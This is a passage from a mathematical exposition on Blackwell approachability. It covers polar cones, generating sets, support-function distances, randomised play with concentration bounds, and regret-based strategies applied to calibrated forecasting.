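The polar of the extended diagonal is a line through the origin, which consists of two opposite rays, so it needs only the checks at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which a = 0 and a = 1 pass. These two points do not form a convex set, so they are not a generator, but the segment between them is. The only new check the segment adds is at the origin, where any action works.

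### Extreme rays are not enough

The positive orthant in the plane consists of all sums of non-negative multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1). These two directions span its extreme rays, the rays that cannot be written as sums of other directions in the cone. Checking only these two directions is not enough, because the action may depend on the direction x, and having a good action for each of two directions does not guarantee one for their sum.

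In this example, the player has two pure actions and the opponent has no influence on the payoffs. Action 1 pays (−1, 2), and action 2 pays (2, −1). The target is the negative orthant.

- For x = (1, 0), action 1 gives an inner product of −1.
- For x = (0, 1), action 2 gives an inner product of −1.
- For x = (1, 1), both actions give an inner product of 1, and so does every mixture of them.

The condition holds in both coordinate directions but fails at (1, 1), and the target cannot be approached. The coordinates of every payoff sum to 1, so the coordinates of the average also sum to 1 after any number of rounds. The point on the line y_1 + y_2 = 1 closest to the negative orthant is (1/2, 1/2), at distance √0.5, or about 0.71, so no strategy can bring the average closer than that.

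The directions that an action handles form a closed convex cone, because adding two inequalities for the same action gives a third. The B-set condition requires these cones, one for each action, to cover C° together. In the example, where directions can be written as (s, 1 − s), action 1 handles those with s ≥ 2/3 and action 2 handles those with s ≤ 1/3. No action, pure or mixed, handles those with 1/3 < s < 2/3, because a mixture's inner product with x lies between those of the two pure actions.

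If every payoff coordinate were lower by 1, action 1 would give (−2, 1) and action 2 would give (1, −2). Action 1 would satisfy the condition for every s ≥ 1/3, and action 2 for every s ≤ 2/3. Together these ranges cover the whole simplex, so the negative orthant would be a B-set. Both games satisfy the condition in the two coordinate directions, so checking only those directions cannot distinguish them.

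Checking extreme rays is enough in one special case, when the same action handles all the extreme rays of the positive orthant. That action also handles all their sums, so its payoff lies in the negative orthant against every b. The player could force the target in a single round and would not need approachability.

*Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* gives a similar example about pursuing several targets at once. The player picks a mixed action (a_1, a_2) and wants to bring the averages of both a_1 and a_2 down to zero. She can hold either one at zero by always playing the other action, but she can't do both, because the averages sum to 1 and so at least one is always 1/2 or more. The paper's method for several targets therefore requires an oracle that can handle every weighted average of their directions, as well as each direction separately.

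Checking the extreme rays is enough when the vector being tested is fixed. For example, a vector y is in the negative orthant of the plane if its inner products with (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are its two coordinates, are non-positive. Bauschke, Bui and Wang (2017), in *Projecting onto the intersection of a cone and a sphere*, prove the general rule that a vector belongs to the polar of a cone if it has a non-positive inner product with every member of a set whose sums and non-negative multiples fill the cone. The rule relies on y staying the same as the direction varies, so it does not carry over to the B-set condition, where the player may answer each direction with a different payoff.

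A finite check can still give an approximate guarantee. Suppose payoffs have length at most R, and the player has found suitable actions for a finite grid of unit directions in C°, such that every unit direction x in C° is within ε of some grid direction x′. Using the action for x′ at x gives

⟨r(a,b), x⟩ = ⟨r(a,b), x′⟩ + ⟨r(a,b), x − x′⟩ ≤ Rε.

If she then follows Blackwell's strategy with these actions, the average payoff is within Rε of C, up to a term of order 1/√T. But the grid has to be fine everywhere, and the number of directions in it grows quickly with the dimension.

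### Generating sets that touch the origin

The definition of a generator requires the multiples of X to fill a closed cone. A compact convex set does not always satisfy this requirement. Take the disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 1), which touches the horizontal axis at the origin. For a point (u, v) with v > 0, the multiple λ(u, v) lies in the disc when

λ(u² + v²) ≤ 2v,

which is true for every small enough λ > 0. So the multiples of the disc include the whole open upper half-plane. They also include the origin, but no other point of the horizontal axis. The point (1, 0) is missing even though it is the limit of the points (1, 1/n), all of which are multiples of points in the disc. Pouchol, Trélat and Zhang (2026), in *Generalisation of Farkas' lemma beyond closedness*, give the same example turned on its side. They also show that the overlap of two such discs, centred at (1, 0) and (0, 1),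 generates the open positive quadrant together with the origin.

Two of Kwon's general statements therefore need an extra hypothesis. The first is that every nonempty compact convex set generates a closed convex cone, namely the polar of its polar. The second is that, for any closed convex set, the polar of the polar consists of the set's non-negative multiples. For the disc, the polar of the polar is the closed upper half-plane, which includes the horizontal axis, but the set of non-negative multiples of the disc does not include that axis.

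The set of nonnegative multiples of members of X is closed if X is nonempty, compact and convex and does not contain the origin. Bauschke, Bui and Wang prove a result of this kind, and *What are Capra-Convex Sets?* (2025) uses a similar one. For the proof, suppose the vectors λ_n x_n converge to y, with each x_n in X and each λ_n ≥ 0. Since X is closed and does not contain the origin, there is some m > 0 such that every member of X has length at least m. Then λ_n is at most ‖λ_n x_n‖/m, which is bounded because λ_n x_n converges. Since X is compact, some subsequence has λ_n converging to some λ ≥ 0 and x_n converging to some x in X. Hence y = λx, which is a nonnegative multiple of a member of X.

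The disc fails because it has nonzero points arbitrarily close to the origin. Reaching (1, 1/n) requires multiplying a point of the disc by at least (n + 1/n)/2, which grows without bound as n increases.

An unbounded closed convex set can generate a cone that is not closed, even if the set misses the origin. For example, the nonnegative multiples of the horizontal line through (0, 1) again form the open upper half-plane plus the origin. Kwon's second statement therefore requires the set to be bounded as well as away from the origin, or some other assumption that makes the cone closed.

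A generator X may still contain the origin. Pouchol and colleagues show that the cone is closed if X contains every sufficiently short vector of the cone, for example when X is the part of the cone inside a norm ball. The cone is also closed whenever X is the convex hull of finitely many points, whether or not X contains the origin. The error does not affect Kwon's generator for subsets of items, because that set is the convex hull of finitely many points and does not contain the origin.

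Even when the multiples of X miss part of the boundary of C°, checking X is enough if the player chooses from a simplex of mixed actions and payoffs are linear in those actions. Suppose that every x in C° is a limit of vectors x_n that are multiples of members of X. By the generating-set lemma, the player has mixed actions a_n with

⟨r(a_n,b), x_n⟩ ≤ 0 for every b.

Because the simplex is compact, some subsequence of the a_n converges to a mixed action a. For each fixed b, r(a_n,b) converges to r(a,b) along this subsequence because r is linear in the player's action. The inner products then converge to ⟨r(a,b), x⟩, which is at most zero. The subsequence does not depend on b, so the same a works for every b.

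The opponent's actions can be anything, because the limit is taken with b held fixed. The argument also covers a player who has finitely many pure actions and cannot mix, because one of her actions must occur infinitely often in the sequence.

With infinitely many pure actions, the conclusion can fail. Suppose action n has payoff (1/n, −1) for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, whatever the opponent does. Let the target be the ray pointing straight down from the origin, whose polar is the closed upper half-plane. For a direction (u, v) with v > 0, the inner product is u/n − v, which is at most zero once n is large enough, so every nonzero direction in the disc satisfies the condition. But the polar also contains (1, 0), where the inner product is 1/n. This is positive for every action, and so for every mixture, which means the ray is not a B-set.

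The player can still approach this ray by playing action t in round t. The first coordinate of the average is then (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T)/T, which tends to zero. No single action satisfies the inequality at (1, 0), but she can choose one that comes as close as she likes.

### Support functions as measures of distance

Any generator X of C° can serve as the set whose support function σ_X measures how far a payoff is from C, because σ_X(y) is at most zero exactly when y is in C. If y is in C, every inner product with a member of C° is non-positive, so σ_X(y) ≤ 0. Conversely, suppose σ_X(y) ≤ 0. Scaling extends the inequality ⟨y, x⟩ ≤ 0 from X to all of C°. If y were outside C, with nearest point p, then x = y − p would be a nonzero member of C°, and by Moreau's decomposition

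⟨y, x⟩ = ⟨p, x⟩ + ⟨x, x⟩ = ‖x‖² > 0,

which is a contradiction. So y is in C.

If X contains the origin, σ_X is never negative and is zero on all of C. Otherwise, σ_X can be negative inside C, where its absolute value measures how much room the player has left. For example, when X is the simplex and C is the negative orthant, a value of −1 means that every coordinate is at most −1.

How closely does σ_X follow the ordinary distance? Suppose the members of X have lengths between m > 0 and M. For any y outside C,

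m d(y, C) ≤ σ_X(y) ≤ M d(y, C).

For the lower bound, let x̂ be the unit vector pointing from p to y. It is in C°, and ⟨y, x̂⟩ = d(y, C). Some multiple of x̂ belongs to X and has length at least m, so σ_X(y) is at least m d(y, C). For the upper bound, any x in X satisfies ⟨p, x⟩ ≤ 0, so ⟨y, x⟩ ≤ ⟨y − p, x⟩ ≤ M d(y, C). For the simplex in d dimensions, m is 1/√d and M is 1. A bound on the largest coordinate therefore also bounds the Euclidean distance to the negative orthant, up to a factor of √d.

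Without a positive m, the distance to the target can be much larger than the support function, as happens with the disc. Its support function is σ(y) = y_2 + ‖y‖, which is zero exactly on the downward ray and positive elsewhere, so it still identifies the target correctly. But at y = (ε, −1) with small ε > 0, the distance from the ray is ε and the support function is only about ε²/2. A player who knows only that this support function falls at rate 1/√T can therefore conclude only that the distance falls at rate T^(−1/4).

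In some problems the player wants an exact distance in a norm other than the Euclidean one. Let N be a norm on payoffs, and let B be the dual unit ball, which consists of all directions x with ⟨y, x⟩ ≤ N(y) for every y. The norm can be recovered from the ball, since N(y) is the largest inner product of y with a member of B. Kwon proves that if X is the part of B inside C°, then

σ_X(y) = min over y′ in C of N(y − y′).

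For the Euclidean norm, this is the formula of Abernethy and colleagues. Kwon's proof writes the distance on the right as

min over y′ in C of max over x in B of ⟨y − y′, x⟩

and uses Sion's minimax theorem to exchange the minimum and the maximum. Now fix x. If x is outside C°, some y′ in C has ⟨y′, x⟩ > 0. Multiplying this y′ by ever larger numbers keeps it in C and makes ⟨y − y′, x⟩ as negative as we like, so such an x cannot attain the maximum. If x is in C°, then −⟨y′, x⟩ is never negative, and its minimum is zero, at y′ = 0. What remains is the maximum of ⟨y, x⟩ over the members of B that lie in C°.

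For the negative orthant in the plane, different generators of the positive orthant give the following values.

| Generator: vectors with no negative coordinate and … | What σ_X(y) measures | y = (3, 4) | y = (3, −2) | y = (−1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length at most 1 | Euclidean distance | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| coordinates summing to at most 1 | distance in the largest-coordinate norm | 4 | 3 | 0 |
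| every coordinate at most 1 | distance in the sum-of-coordinates norm | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| coordinates summing to exactly 1 | largest coordinate | 4 | 3 | −1 |

The norms in the second and third rows use absolute values of coordinates. The second and fourth generators give the same value outside the target, but only the simplex in the last row gives negative values inside it.

All four sets generate the same cone, so any of them works for checking the B-set condition. The choice of set determines which quantity the resulting strategy keeps small. Kwon observes that the Euclidean distance is seldom the quantity of interest in online learning. In the regret game, for example, the player wants to bound her largest average regret, which equals the support function of the simplex.

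## What mixed actions and linear payoffs change

Matching pennies is the earlier coin game with different stakes. The player loses 1 if the two sides match, gains 1 if they differ, and wants an average loss of at most 0. The target is the half-line (−∞, 0], a closed convex cone in one dimension. Its polar cone, [0, ∞), consists of the non-negative multiples of x = 1, so only that direction needs checking. The player needs an action that loses at most 0 against both heads and tails.

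Neither pure action works, since heads loses 1 against heads and tails loses 1 against tails. Showing each side with probability 1/2 gives an expected loss of 0 against both, so the target is a B-set for a player who can mix. Without mixing she can't approach it, because an opponent who knows the rule she uses to choose each side from past play can match her in every round and keep her average loss at 1.

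### The condition for mixed actions

Let the player have pure actions 1 to n, with a payoff r(i,b) for each pure action i and each b. The formula for expected payoffs extends r linearly from pure actions to mixed ones. Kwon defines a closed convex cone C to be a B-set for the game with mixed actions if, for every x in C°, there is a mixed action a such that

a(1)⟨r(1,b), x⟩ + … + a(n)⟨r(n,b), x⟩ ≤ 0 for every b.

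This is the earlier condition for cones, except that the oracle now returns a point in the simplex of mixed actions. The generating-set lemma still applies, so we only need to check the directions in a generating set of C°.

For a fixed x, each pure action has a list of inner products, one for each b. A mixed action's list is the weighted average of these lists. An action satisfies the condition if its list has no positive entry. In matching pennies the pure actions' lists are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and their equal mixture has the list (0, 0), so the mixture satisfies the condition although neither pure action does.

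Mixing therefore helps only when the pure actions do badly against different moves of the opponent. If a single b gives every pure action a positive inner product, it also gives every mixture a positive inner product. This is why mixing did not help in the earlier game with payoffs (−1, 2) and (2, −1), where the opponent's moves did not affect the payoff.

### Where convexity matters

The B-set condition does not restrict the opponent's action set, which may be infinite or in several pieces. Payoffs may depend on the opponent's action b in any bounded way. If the inequality holds for every b, it also holds when averaged over the probabilities in a mixed action. The player therefore needs to check only the opponent's pure actions, as *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability* does.

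The condition is also necessary for approaching a cone, for any set of opponent actions. Suppose it fails at some x, and let v(a) be the supremum over b of ⟨r(a,b), x⟩ for each mixed action a. Then v(a) > 0 for every a. Since v is a supremum of linear functions of a, it attains its minimum m on the simplex, so m > 0. An opponent who knows the player's mixed action can therefore keep the expected inner product at least m/2 in every round. Every point of C has a non-positive inner product with x, so the average of the expected payoffs stays at least m/(2‖x‖) from C.

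By contrast, checking the response condition only against pure actions can mislead the player. Consider a modified game in which she loses 3 on a match and still gains 1 on a mismatch. Against each pure b, she can show the other side and get a loss of −1. But if the opponent tosses a fair coin, both of her actions have an expected loss of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. She can also limit her expected loss to 1 by tossing a fair coin herself, so the value of the game is 1 and she can't approach (−∞, 0]. The response condition correctly fails once it includes the opponent's mixed actions, because she has no good reply to the fair coin.

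Telgarsky gives a general way to construct such examples. It starts with a scalar game in which the player can guarantee a lower loss by replying to b than by committing first. The target is the half-line that ends midway between the two losses, which the player can reach by replying but can't force by committing. When the opponent plays pure actions, the game above has losses of −1 and 1, so the midpoint is 0.

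The player's action set must be convex too. If the opponent in the original matching pennies can mix and shows heads with probability q, a player restricted to pure actions has expected loss 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. One of these is always at most 0, so she has a good pure reply to every mixed action. But, as before, no single pure action is good against every b.

Neither example contradicts the equivalence of the two conditions, because its proof uses the minimax theorem, which needs both action sets to be convex.

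If the opponent's action set is not convex, the player can apply the response condition to probability distributions over it. This is unnecessary in many regret games, because the opponent's action b is a list of payoffs from a convex set such as [−1, 1]^d and regret is linear in b. A mixture of lists therefore gives the same expected regret as their average, which is already one of the opponent's actions.

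### Applying a linear map to the payoffs

Sometimes the player cares about linear combinations of the components of r, such as sums or differences. Let L be a matrix that maps each payoff r(a,b) to a new payoff Lr(a,b), and let C be a closed convex cone in the space of new payoffs. Since L is linear, the average of the new payoffs is L applied to the average of the old ones.

Write Lᵀ for the transpose of L. For any y and x,

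⟨Ly, x⟩ = ⟨y, Lᵀx⟩.

An action therefore satisfies the B-set inequality for Lr at x exactly when it satisfies the inequality for r at Lᵀx. So C is a B-set for Lr if and only if, for every x in C°, the player has an action that satisfies the inequality for r at Lᵀx.

If X generates C°, she need only check the image LᵀX, by the same scaling argument as in the generating-set lemma. The image is also compact and convex. Kwon's generator for choosing subsets of items is the image of a simplex under a linear map. The measure of distance carries over as well, because

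σ_X(Ly) = σ_{LᵀX}(y),

so a player who keeps one of these quantities small keeps the other small.

We can check this on the diagonal game. Let L(y_1, y_2) = y_1 − y_2, and let the target for this difference be {0}. The polar of {0} is the whole line, which is generated by the interval [−1, 1]. Since Lᵀx = (x, −x), Lᵀ maps this interval to the segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), the same segment found earlier by extending the diagonal to a full line.

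The rule also shows when a new requirement costs nothing. Suppose the negative orthant in the plane is a B-set for r, and the player now wants the average of y_1 + y_2 to be at most zero as well. The map is L(y_1, y_2) = (y_1, y_2, y_1 + y_2), the new target is the negative orthant in three dimensions, and

Lᵀ(x_1, x_2, x_3) = (x_1 + x_3, x_2 + x_3).

For non-negative x, this is in the positive orthant, where she already has an action for every direction. The same holds for any number of extra coordinates that are non-negative combinations of the old ones.

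If the third coordinate is instead the difference y_1 − y_2, then x = (0, 0, 1) gives the direction (1, −1), which is outside the positive orthant and needs a new check. A player who receives (−1, −2) in every round meets the two original requirements but violates the new one, since the difference is 1.

In terms of the original payoffs, her target is the set of all y with Ly in C. The polar of this set is Lᵀ(C°) together with any boundary directions that Lᵀ(C°) lacks. With mixed actions, the limit argument for generating sets that touch the origin covers these directions, so they need no separate check.

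*Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* (2024) uses linear transformations to relate regret problems. If two problems are linearly equivalent, as the paper defines it, an algorithm for one yields an algorithm for the other with exactly the same regret in every run. That definition matches the alternatives in the two problems one to one, whereas L may discard information, as the difference y_1 − y_2 does.

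### Playing the mixture or drawing from it

Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2011) distinguish two protocols in *Robust approachability and regret minimization in games with partial monitoring*. In one, the player plays the mixed action itself and receives r(a_t,b_t), as when an investor splits her money among several assets. The D/√T bound for Blackwell's strategy applies to this protocol unchanged.

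In the other protocol, the player plays a pure action at random. Kwon sets out the order of moves in round t as follows:

- the player chooses a mixed action a_t;
- the opponent chooses b_t, and may know a_t;
- the player draws a pure action i_t from a_t;
- the player observes the payoff r(i_t,b_t).

The opponent may know the distribution and all past draws, but b_t must not depend on the current draw. Under this condition, the expected value of r(i_t,b_t), given everything that happened before the draw, is r(a_t,b_t). If the opponent could see the draw in matching pennies, he would match it every time, and the even mixture would be useless.

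The player must also make a new random draw in each round. Suppose she tosses a coin once and shows that side in every round, against an opponent who always shows heads. Her expected average loss is 0, but her actual average loss is either 1 or −1, each with probability 1/2. An opponent who adapts would observe her first move and match her from the second round on.

Mannor and colleagues note that the same condition characterises the approachable closed convex sets in both protocols. But the speed of approach can differ. In matching pennies, a player who receives the expected payoff of the even mixture has an average loss of exactly 0 after every round. If she instead draws an action from that mixture, each round's loss is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and her expected distance from the target after T rounds is about 0.4/√T for large T. Against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, no other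 strategy improves on this, because her losses have the same distribution whatever she shows.

Blackwell's strategy for the diagonal game plays only 0 and 1, so a player who has to draw actions at random adds no noise and keeps the bound of 1/(T√2). Copying the opponent's last move requires mixing if that move lies strictly between 0 and 1, and drawing would then add noise.

### Bounds for drawn actions

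The strategies in the next section choose a direction x_t from a generator X of C° in each round and play a_t = a(x_t). For every sequence of payoffs they satisfy

σ_X(r̄_T) ≤ β_T + (Z_1 + … + Z_T)/T, where Z_t = ⟨r_t, x_t⟩,

and β_T is a regret bound of order 1/√T, which the next section derives. When the player receives r(a_t,b_t), the B-set condition makes every Z_t non-positive, so σ_X(r̄_T) is at most β_T.

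When she draws, an individual Z_t may be positive. In matching pennies, for instance, x_t is always 1 and Z_t is the loss in round t. But x_t depends only on earlier rounds, so the player knows it before she draws i_t. Given everything before the draw, the expected value of Z_t is therefore

⟨r(a_t,b_t), x_t⟩ ≤ 0.

The running totals of such a sequence form a supermartingale, a random process whose expected next value is at most its current value. This gives Kwon's three guarantees.

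The first is a bound in expectation. Each Z_t has expected value at most zero, so the expected value of σ_X(r̄_T) is at most β_T. Since r̄_T is the average of the payoffs actually drawn, this bounds how far the player's own average strays in expectation. The player who tossed only once had no such bound, although her expected average loss was 0.

The second guarantee holds with high probability. If payoffs have norm at most R and the directions in X have dual norm at most M, then |Z_t| is at most c = RM. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds the chance that S_T = Z_1 + … + Z_T is large.

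To prove it, take λ > 0. The exponential function is convex, so on the interval from −c to c its graph lies below the chord joining its endpoints. Since Z_t has conditional mean at most zero, the conditional expectation of exp(λZ_t) is at most

(exp(λc) + exp(−λc))/2 ≤ exp(λ²c²/2).

Multiplying these bounds round by round shows that the expected value of exp(λS_T) is at most exp(λ²c²T/2). By Markov's inequality, for any s > 0,

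P(S_T ≥ s) ≤ exp(−λs + λ²c²T/2).

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = s/(c²T), where it equals exp(−s²/(2c²T)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for s gives Kwon's bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

σ_X(r̄_T) ≤ β_T + RM √(2 log(1/δ)/T).

In matching pennies, R and M are both 1. The term β_T is zero, because the generator has only one point and σ_X(r̄_T) is the average loss. After 10,000 rounds, the average loss is at most 0.030 with probability at least 99%. The normal approximation gives about 0.023, so the inequality is not very loose here.

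The sampling term need not grow with the number of coordinates d. Suppose C is the negative orthant, X is the simplex, and every payoff coordinate lies between −R and R. Then Z_t is a weighted average of coordinates and also lies between −R and R, so the sampling term is R√(2 log(1/δ)/T) in any dimension. Measuring payoffs by Euclidean length instead could require replacing R with R√d.

The third guarantee is that, with probability 1, the limit superior of σ_X(r̄_T) is at most zero. Setting δ = 1/T² in the high-probability bound for each T makes the sampling term 2RM√(log T/T), which still tends to zero. The failure probabilities 1/T² have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1, the bound fails in only finitely many rounds.

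The same choice of δ gives the uniformity that approachability requires. Mannor and colleagues point out that the failure probabilities can be added. The probability that the bound fails in at least one round from T₀ on is at most 1/T₀² + 1/(T₀ + 1)² + …, which is at most 1/(T₀ − 1). This limit on the failure probability does not depend on the opponent.

### Which average to steer by

A player who draws her actions at random can run Blackwell's strategy on either the average of the payoffs she received or the average of the expected payoffs r(a_t,b_t).

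Using received payoffs requires only a small change to the proof of Blackwell's theorem. The middle term in the recursion is now at most zero in conditional expectation, so

E[(T+1)²δ_{T+1}² | the first T rounds] ≤ T²δ_T² + D².

Adding up gives E[δ_T²] ≤ D²/T, and the expected distance is therefore at most D/√T. To control all later rounds at once, Perchet adds to δ_T² an allowance for future noise. With the bound D this can be

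W_T = δ_T² + D²(1/(T+1)² + 1/(T+2)² + …).

In each round, the recursion adds at most D²/(T+1)² to the expected squared distance, and the allowance falls by D²/(T+1)². W_T is therefore a non-negative supermartingale with expected value at most 2D²/T. By Doob's maximal inequality, the probability that the distance reaches η in round T or later is at most 2D²/(η²T).

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, prove a rate of only T^(−1/4) for received payoffs. They bound the squared distance to the target by a term of order 1/T plus an average of martingale noise of order 1/√T, then take the square root. The noise in each round is multiplied by the current distance to the target, which shrinks as play goes on, but their estimate replaces that distance with a constant. Perchet's argument shows that the slower rate comes from this estimate, not from the strategy.

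Their remedy is to choose actions based on expected payoffs, which gives a rate of 1/√T and a better dependence on δ. Mannor and colleagues state bounds for both versions. In these bounds, R is now an upper limit on the Euclidean length of payoffs.

| Average used for steering | Bound on the distance of received payoffs, with probability at least 1 − δ | Rounds covered | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
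| received payoffs | 2R√(2/(δT)) | T and all later rounds at once | 28.3R/√T | 283R/√T |
| expected payoffs | (2R/√T)(1 + 2√log(2/δ)) | round T only | 11.2R/√T | 14.6R/√T |

The bound for expected payoffs grows much more slowly as δ shrinks, but it covers only a single round. For cones, the difference in how the bounds depend on δ again comes from the proof technique. Kwon shows that Blackwell's strategy belongs to the family his theorem covers, so a player who uses received payoffs to choose actions also gets a sampling term proportional to √log(1/δ).

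The strategy that uses expected payoffs works because the average payoff of the drawn actions stays close to the average expected payoff. Let G_t = r(i_t,b_t) − r(a_t,b_t) be the gap in round t. Its conditional mean is zero, so when we expand ‖G_1 + … + G_T‖², the cross terms vanish in expectation. Each remaining term has expected value at most R², so the expected distance between the two averages is at most R/√T. Bernstein and Shimkin use the triangle inequality to add this distance to the distance between the average expected payoff and the target, which gives their strategy's guarantee for drawn actions.

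Analysing expected payoffs also gives a cleaner statement, as *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability* points out. The bound then holds deterministically for each sequence of the opponent's pure actions, and drawing the player's actions at random adds an error of order 1/√T. To use expected payoffs, however, the player must be able to calculate the payoffs her other pure actions would have given, which usually means observing b_t.

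## From the condition to a strategy with a rate

Blackwell's strategy finds a direction by projecting the average payoff onto the target, and the oracle turns that direction into an action. The player can instead let any low-regret learning algorithm choose the direction. The algorithm's regret bound then gives the rate of approach, and the player can choose how to measure distance to the target.

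### Learning to choose a direction

In online linear optimisation, a learner has a compact convex set X. In each round she picks a point x_t in X, then sees a vector r_t and earns ⟨r_t, x_t⟩. An adversary may choose the vectors. Her total regret after T rounds is

Reg_T = max over x in X of ⟨r_1 + … + r_T, x⟩ − (⟨r_1, x_1⟩ + … + ⟨r_T, x_T⟩).

The obvious rule, follow-the-leader, is to pick the point that would have earned the most so far. *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability* gives a simple example where it fails. Let X be the interval [−1, 1], and let the numbers r_t be −1, 2, −2, 2, −2 and so on. Their total alternates between −1 and 1. The leader is always the endpoint with the same sign as the total, and the next number always has the opposite sign, so the learner loses 2 in every round after the first. She would have lost nothing by staying at 0. After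 10,000 rounds her regret is about 20,000.

The rule fails because it jumps from one end of X to the other when the total barely changes. Follow-the-regularised-leader prevents this by subtracting a penalty h(x), called a regulariser:

x_t = the point of X that maximises η_{t−1}⟨r_1 + … + r_{t−1}, x⟩ − h(x).

The positive numbers η_t are step sizes. A smaller step size gives the penalty more weight. The regulariser is strictly convex and lower semicontinuous on X, so there is exactly one maximiser.

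The regret bound depends on three constants.

- Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest values of h on X.
- K measures how strongly h curves. For some norm, all x and x′ in X and all λ between 0 and 1, h(λx + (1 − λ)x′) ≤ λh(x) + (1 − λ)h(x′) − ½Kλ(1 − λ)‖x − x′‖².
- M bounds the size of the vectors r_t in the dual norm, so that ⟨r_t, x⟩ ≤ M‖x‖ for every x.

With η_t = √(ΔK/(M²t)), the total regret is at most 2M√(ΔT/K). In the example, with h(x) = x²/2, we have Δ = 1/2, K = 1 and M = 2. The learner now plays the total multiplied by a step size of about 0.35/√t, which keeps her close to 0. Her regret after 10,000 rounds is about 141, below the bound of 283.

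To prove the bound, first add a constant to h so that its smallest value on X is 0. This changes none of the learner's choices. Write Y_t for r_1 + … + r_t, and let

V(Y, η) = max over x in X of ⟨Y, x⟩ − h(x)/η.

The point x_t attains this maximum for Y_{t−1} and η_{t−1}. Since h is strongly convex, any other x falls short of the maximum by at least K‖x − x_t‖²/(2η_{t−1}). When r_t arrives, x can earn at most M‖x − x_t‖ more from it than x_t does. For any distance u, the difference Mu − Ku²/(2η) is at most ηM²/(2K), so

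V(Y_t, η_{t−1}) ≤ V(Y_{t−1}, η_{t−1}) + ⟨r_t, x_t⟩ + η_{t−1}M²/(2K).

Reducing the step size from η_{t−1} to η_t cannot increase V, because h is never negative. V starts at 0 and ends no lower than the best fixed point's earnings minus Δ/η_T. Adding up the rounds gives

Reg_T ≤ Δ/η_T + (M²/(2K))(η_0 + … + η_{T−1}).

With the step sizes above and η_0 = η_1, each of the two terms is at most M√(ΔT/K). (The proof that Kwon gives leaves K out of the step size near the end, but the step size in his theorem is correct.)

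### From directions to actions

Now let C be a closed convex cone that is a B-set, let a(x) be its oracle, and let X be a generator of C°. In round t,

- the learning algorithm picks a direction x_t in X;
- the player plays a_t = a(x_t);
- the opponent chooses b_t, and the player observes r_t = r(a_t, b_t);
- the player feeds r_t back to the learning algorithm.

The algorithm earns most in directions in which the payoffs stray from the target, while the oracle ensures that it never earns a positive amount. Dividing the definition of regret by T and rearranging gives

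σ_X(r̄_T) = Reg_T/T + (⟨r_1, x_1⟩ + … + ⟨r_T, x_T⟩)/T ≤ Reg_T/T,

because the B-set condition makes every ⟨r_t, x_t⟩ non-positive. With follow-the-regularised-leader this becomes

σ_X(r̄_T) ≤ 2M√(Δ/(KT)),

which is Kwon's main theorem and the value of β_T in the bounds for drawn actions. It holds in every round, for arbitrary action sets and against an opponent who sees a_t. If the player draws pure actions at random, the inner products are non-positive only on average, which adds the sampling terms found earlier.

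The strategy queries the oracle only for directions in X, which gives a second reason why checking the condition on a generator is enough, without the scaling argument in the generating-set lemma. The bound also holds for a compact convex X that generates only part of C°, but a small σ_X(r̄_T) then doesn't guarantee that the average is close to C.

In its one-dimensional form, the diagonal game has payoff a − b, target {0} and X = [−1, 1]. With h(x) = x²/2, the player plays 0 when her total is ahead and 1 when it is behind, as under Blackwell's strategy. Here M = 1, so the average difference is at most √2/√T in absolute value, and the average payoff is within 1/√T of the diagonal. This bound guarantees a distance of at most 0.01 after 10,000 rounds, although the same play reaches that distance in 71.

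The gap arises because the proof discards the sum of ⟨r_t, x_t⟩, which may be very negative. If the payoffs in a game with target {0} are −1, 2, −2, 2 and so on, follow-the-leader has regret of about 2T, yet the average payoff is only 1/T from the target. Low regret is sufficient but not necessary for approaching the target.

In *No-regret Algorithms for Online Convex Programs* (2007), Gordon built learning algorithms that steer a vector of regrets towards a cone. Abernethy and colleagues then showed how to turn any algorithm for online linear optimisation into an approachability strategy, with distance to the target measured in the Euclidean norm. Kwon later allowed any generator, not only the one that gives the Euclidean distance.

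### Choosing the generator chooses the distance

The theorem bounds σ_X, so the player can choose X to match the quantity she cares about, such as the distance to C in a particular norm. The regulariser affects the guarantee through the constants Δ and K, but does not change what σ_X measures.

Suppose the target is the negative orthant in d dimensions and every payoff coordinate lies between −1 and 1. Using the Euclidean ball and h(x) = ‖x‖²/2 gives M = √d and a bound of √(2d/T). Switching to the simplex but keeping this regulariser gives √(2(d − 1)/T), which is hardly better, even though the bound now covers only the largest coordinate. Pairing the simplex with an entropy regulariser gives exponential weights and improves the bound to 2√(log d/T). For d = 100 and T = 10,000, the three bounds are 0.141, 0.141 and 0.043.

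Abernethy and colleagues used a different norm for calibrated forecasting. A weather forecaster announces a probability of rain from the grid 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. She is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days she announces 30%, and likewise for every other value. If she announces i/m with probability a(i), coordinate i of the payoff is a(i)(b − i/m), where b is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Her calibration error is the sum of the absolute values of the average payoff's coordinates. This sum is the support function of the cube X of vectors whose coordinates lie between −1 and 1, so she runs the learning algorithm on the cube with the origin as the target.

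Given a direction x, with coordinates x_0 to x_m, the oracle works as follows.

- If x_0 ≤ 0, announce 0.
- Otherwise, if x_m ≥ 0, announce 1.
- Otherwise, find neighbouring values with x_i > 0 and x_{i+1} ≤ 0. Announce one of the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to |x_i| and |x_{i+1}|. If x_{i+1} = 0, announce (i + 1)/m.

In the first two cases the inner product of the payoff with x is at most zero. In the third, the terms containing b cancel, leaving at most 1/(2m). If an oracle guarantees only that the inner product is at most ε, the bound grows by ε, so the calibration error is at most 1/(2m) + √(2(m + 1)/T), before any sampling error. With m = 10 and 10,000 days this is 0.050 + 0.047. A binary search finds the neighbouring values in about log m steps. This algorithm was the first whose running time per round grew only logarithmically with the fineness of the grid.

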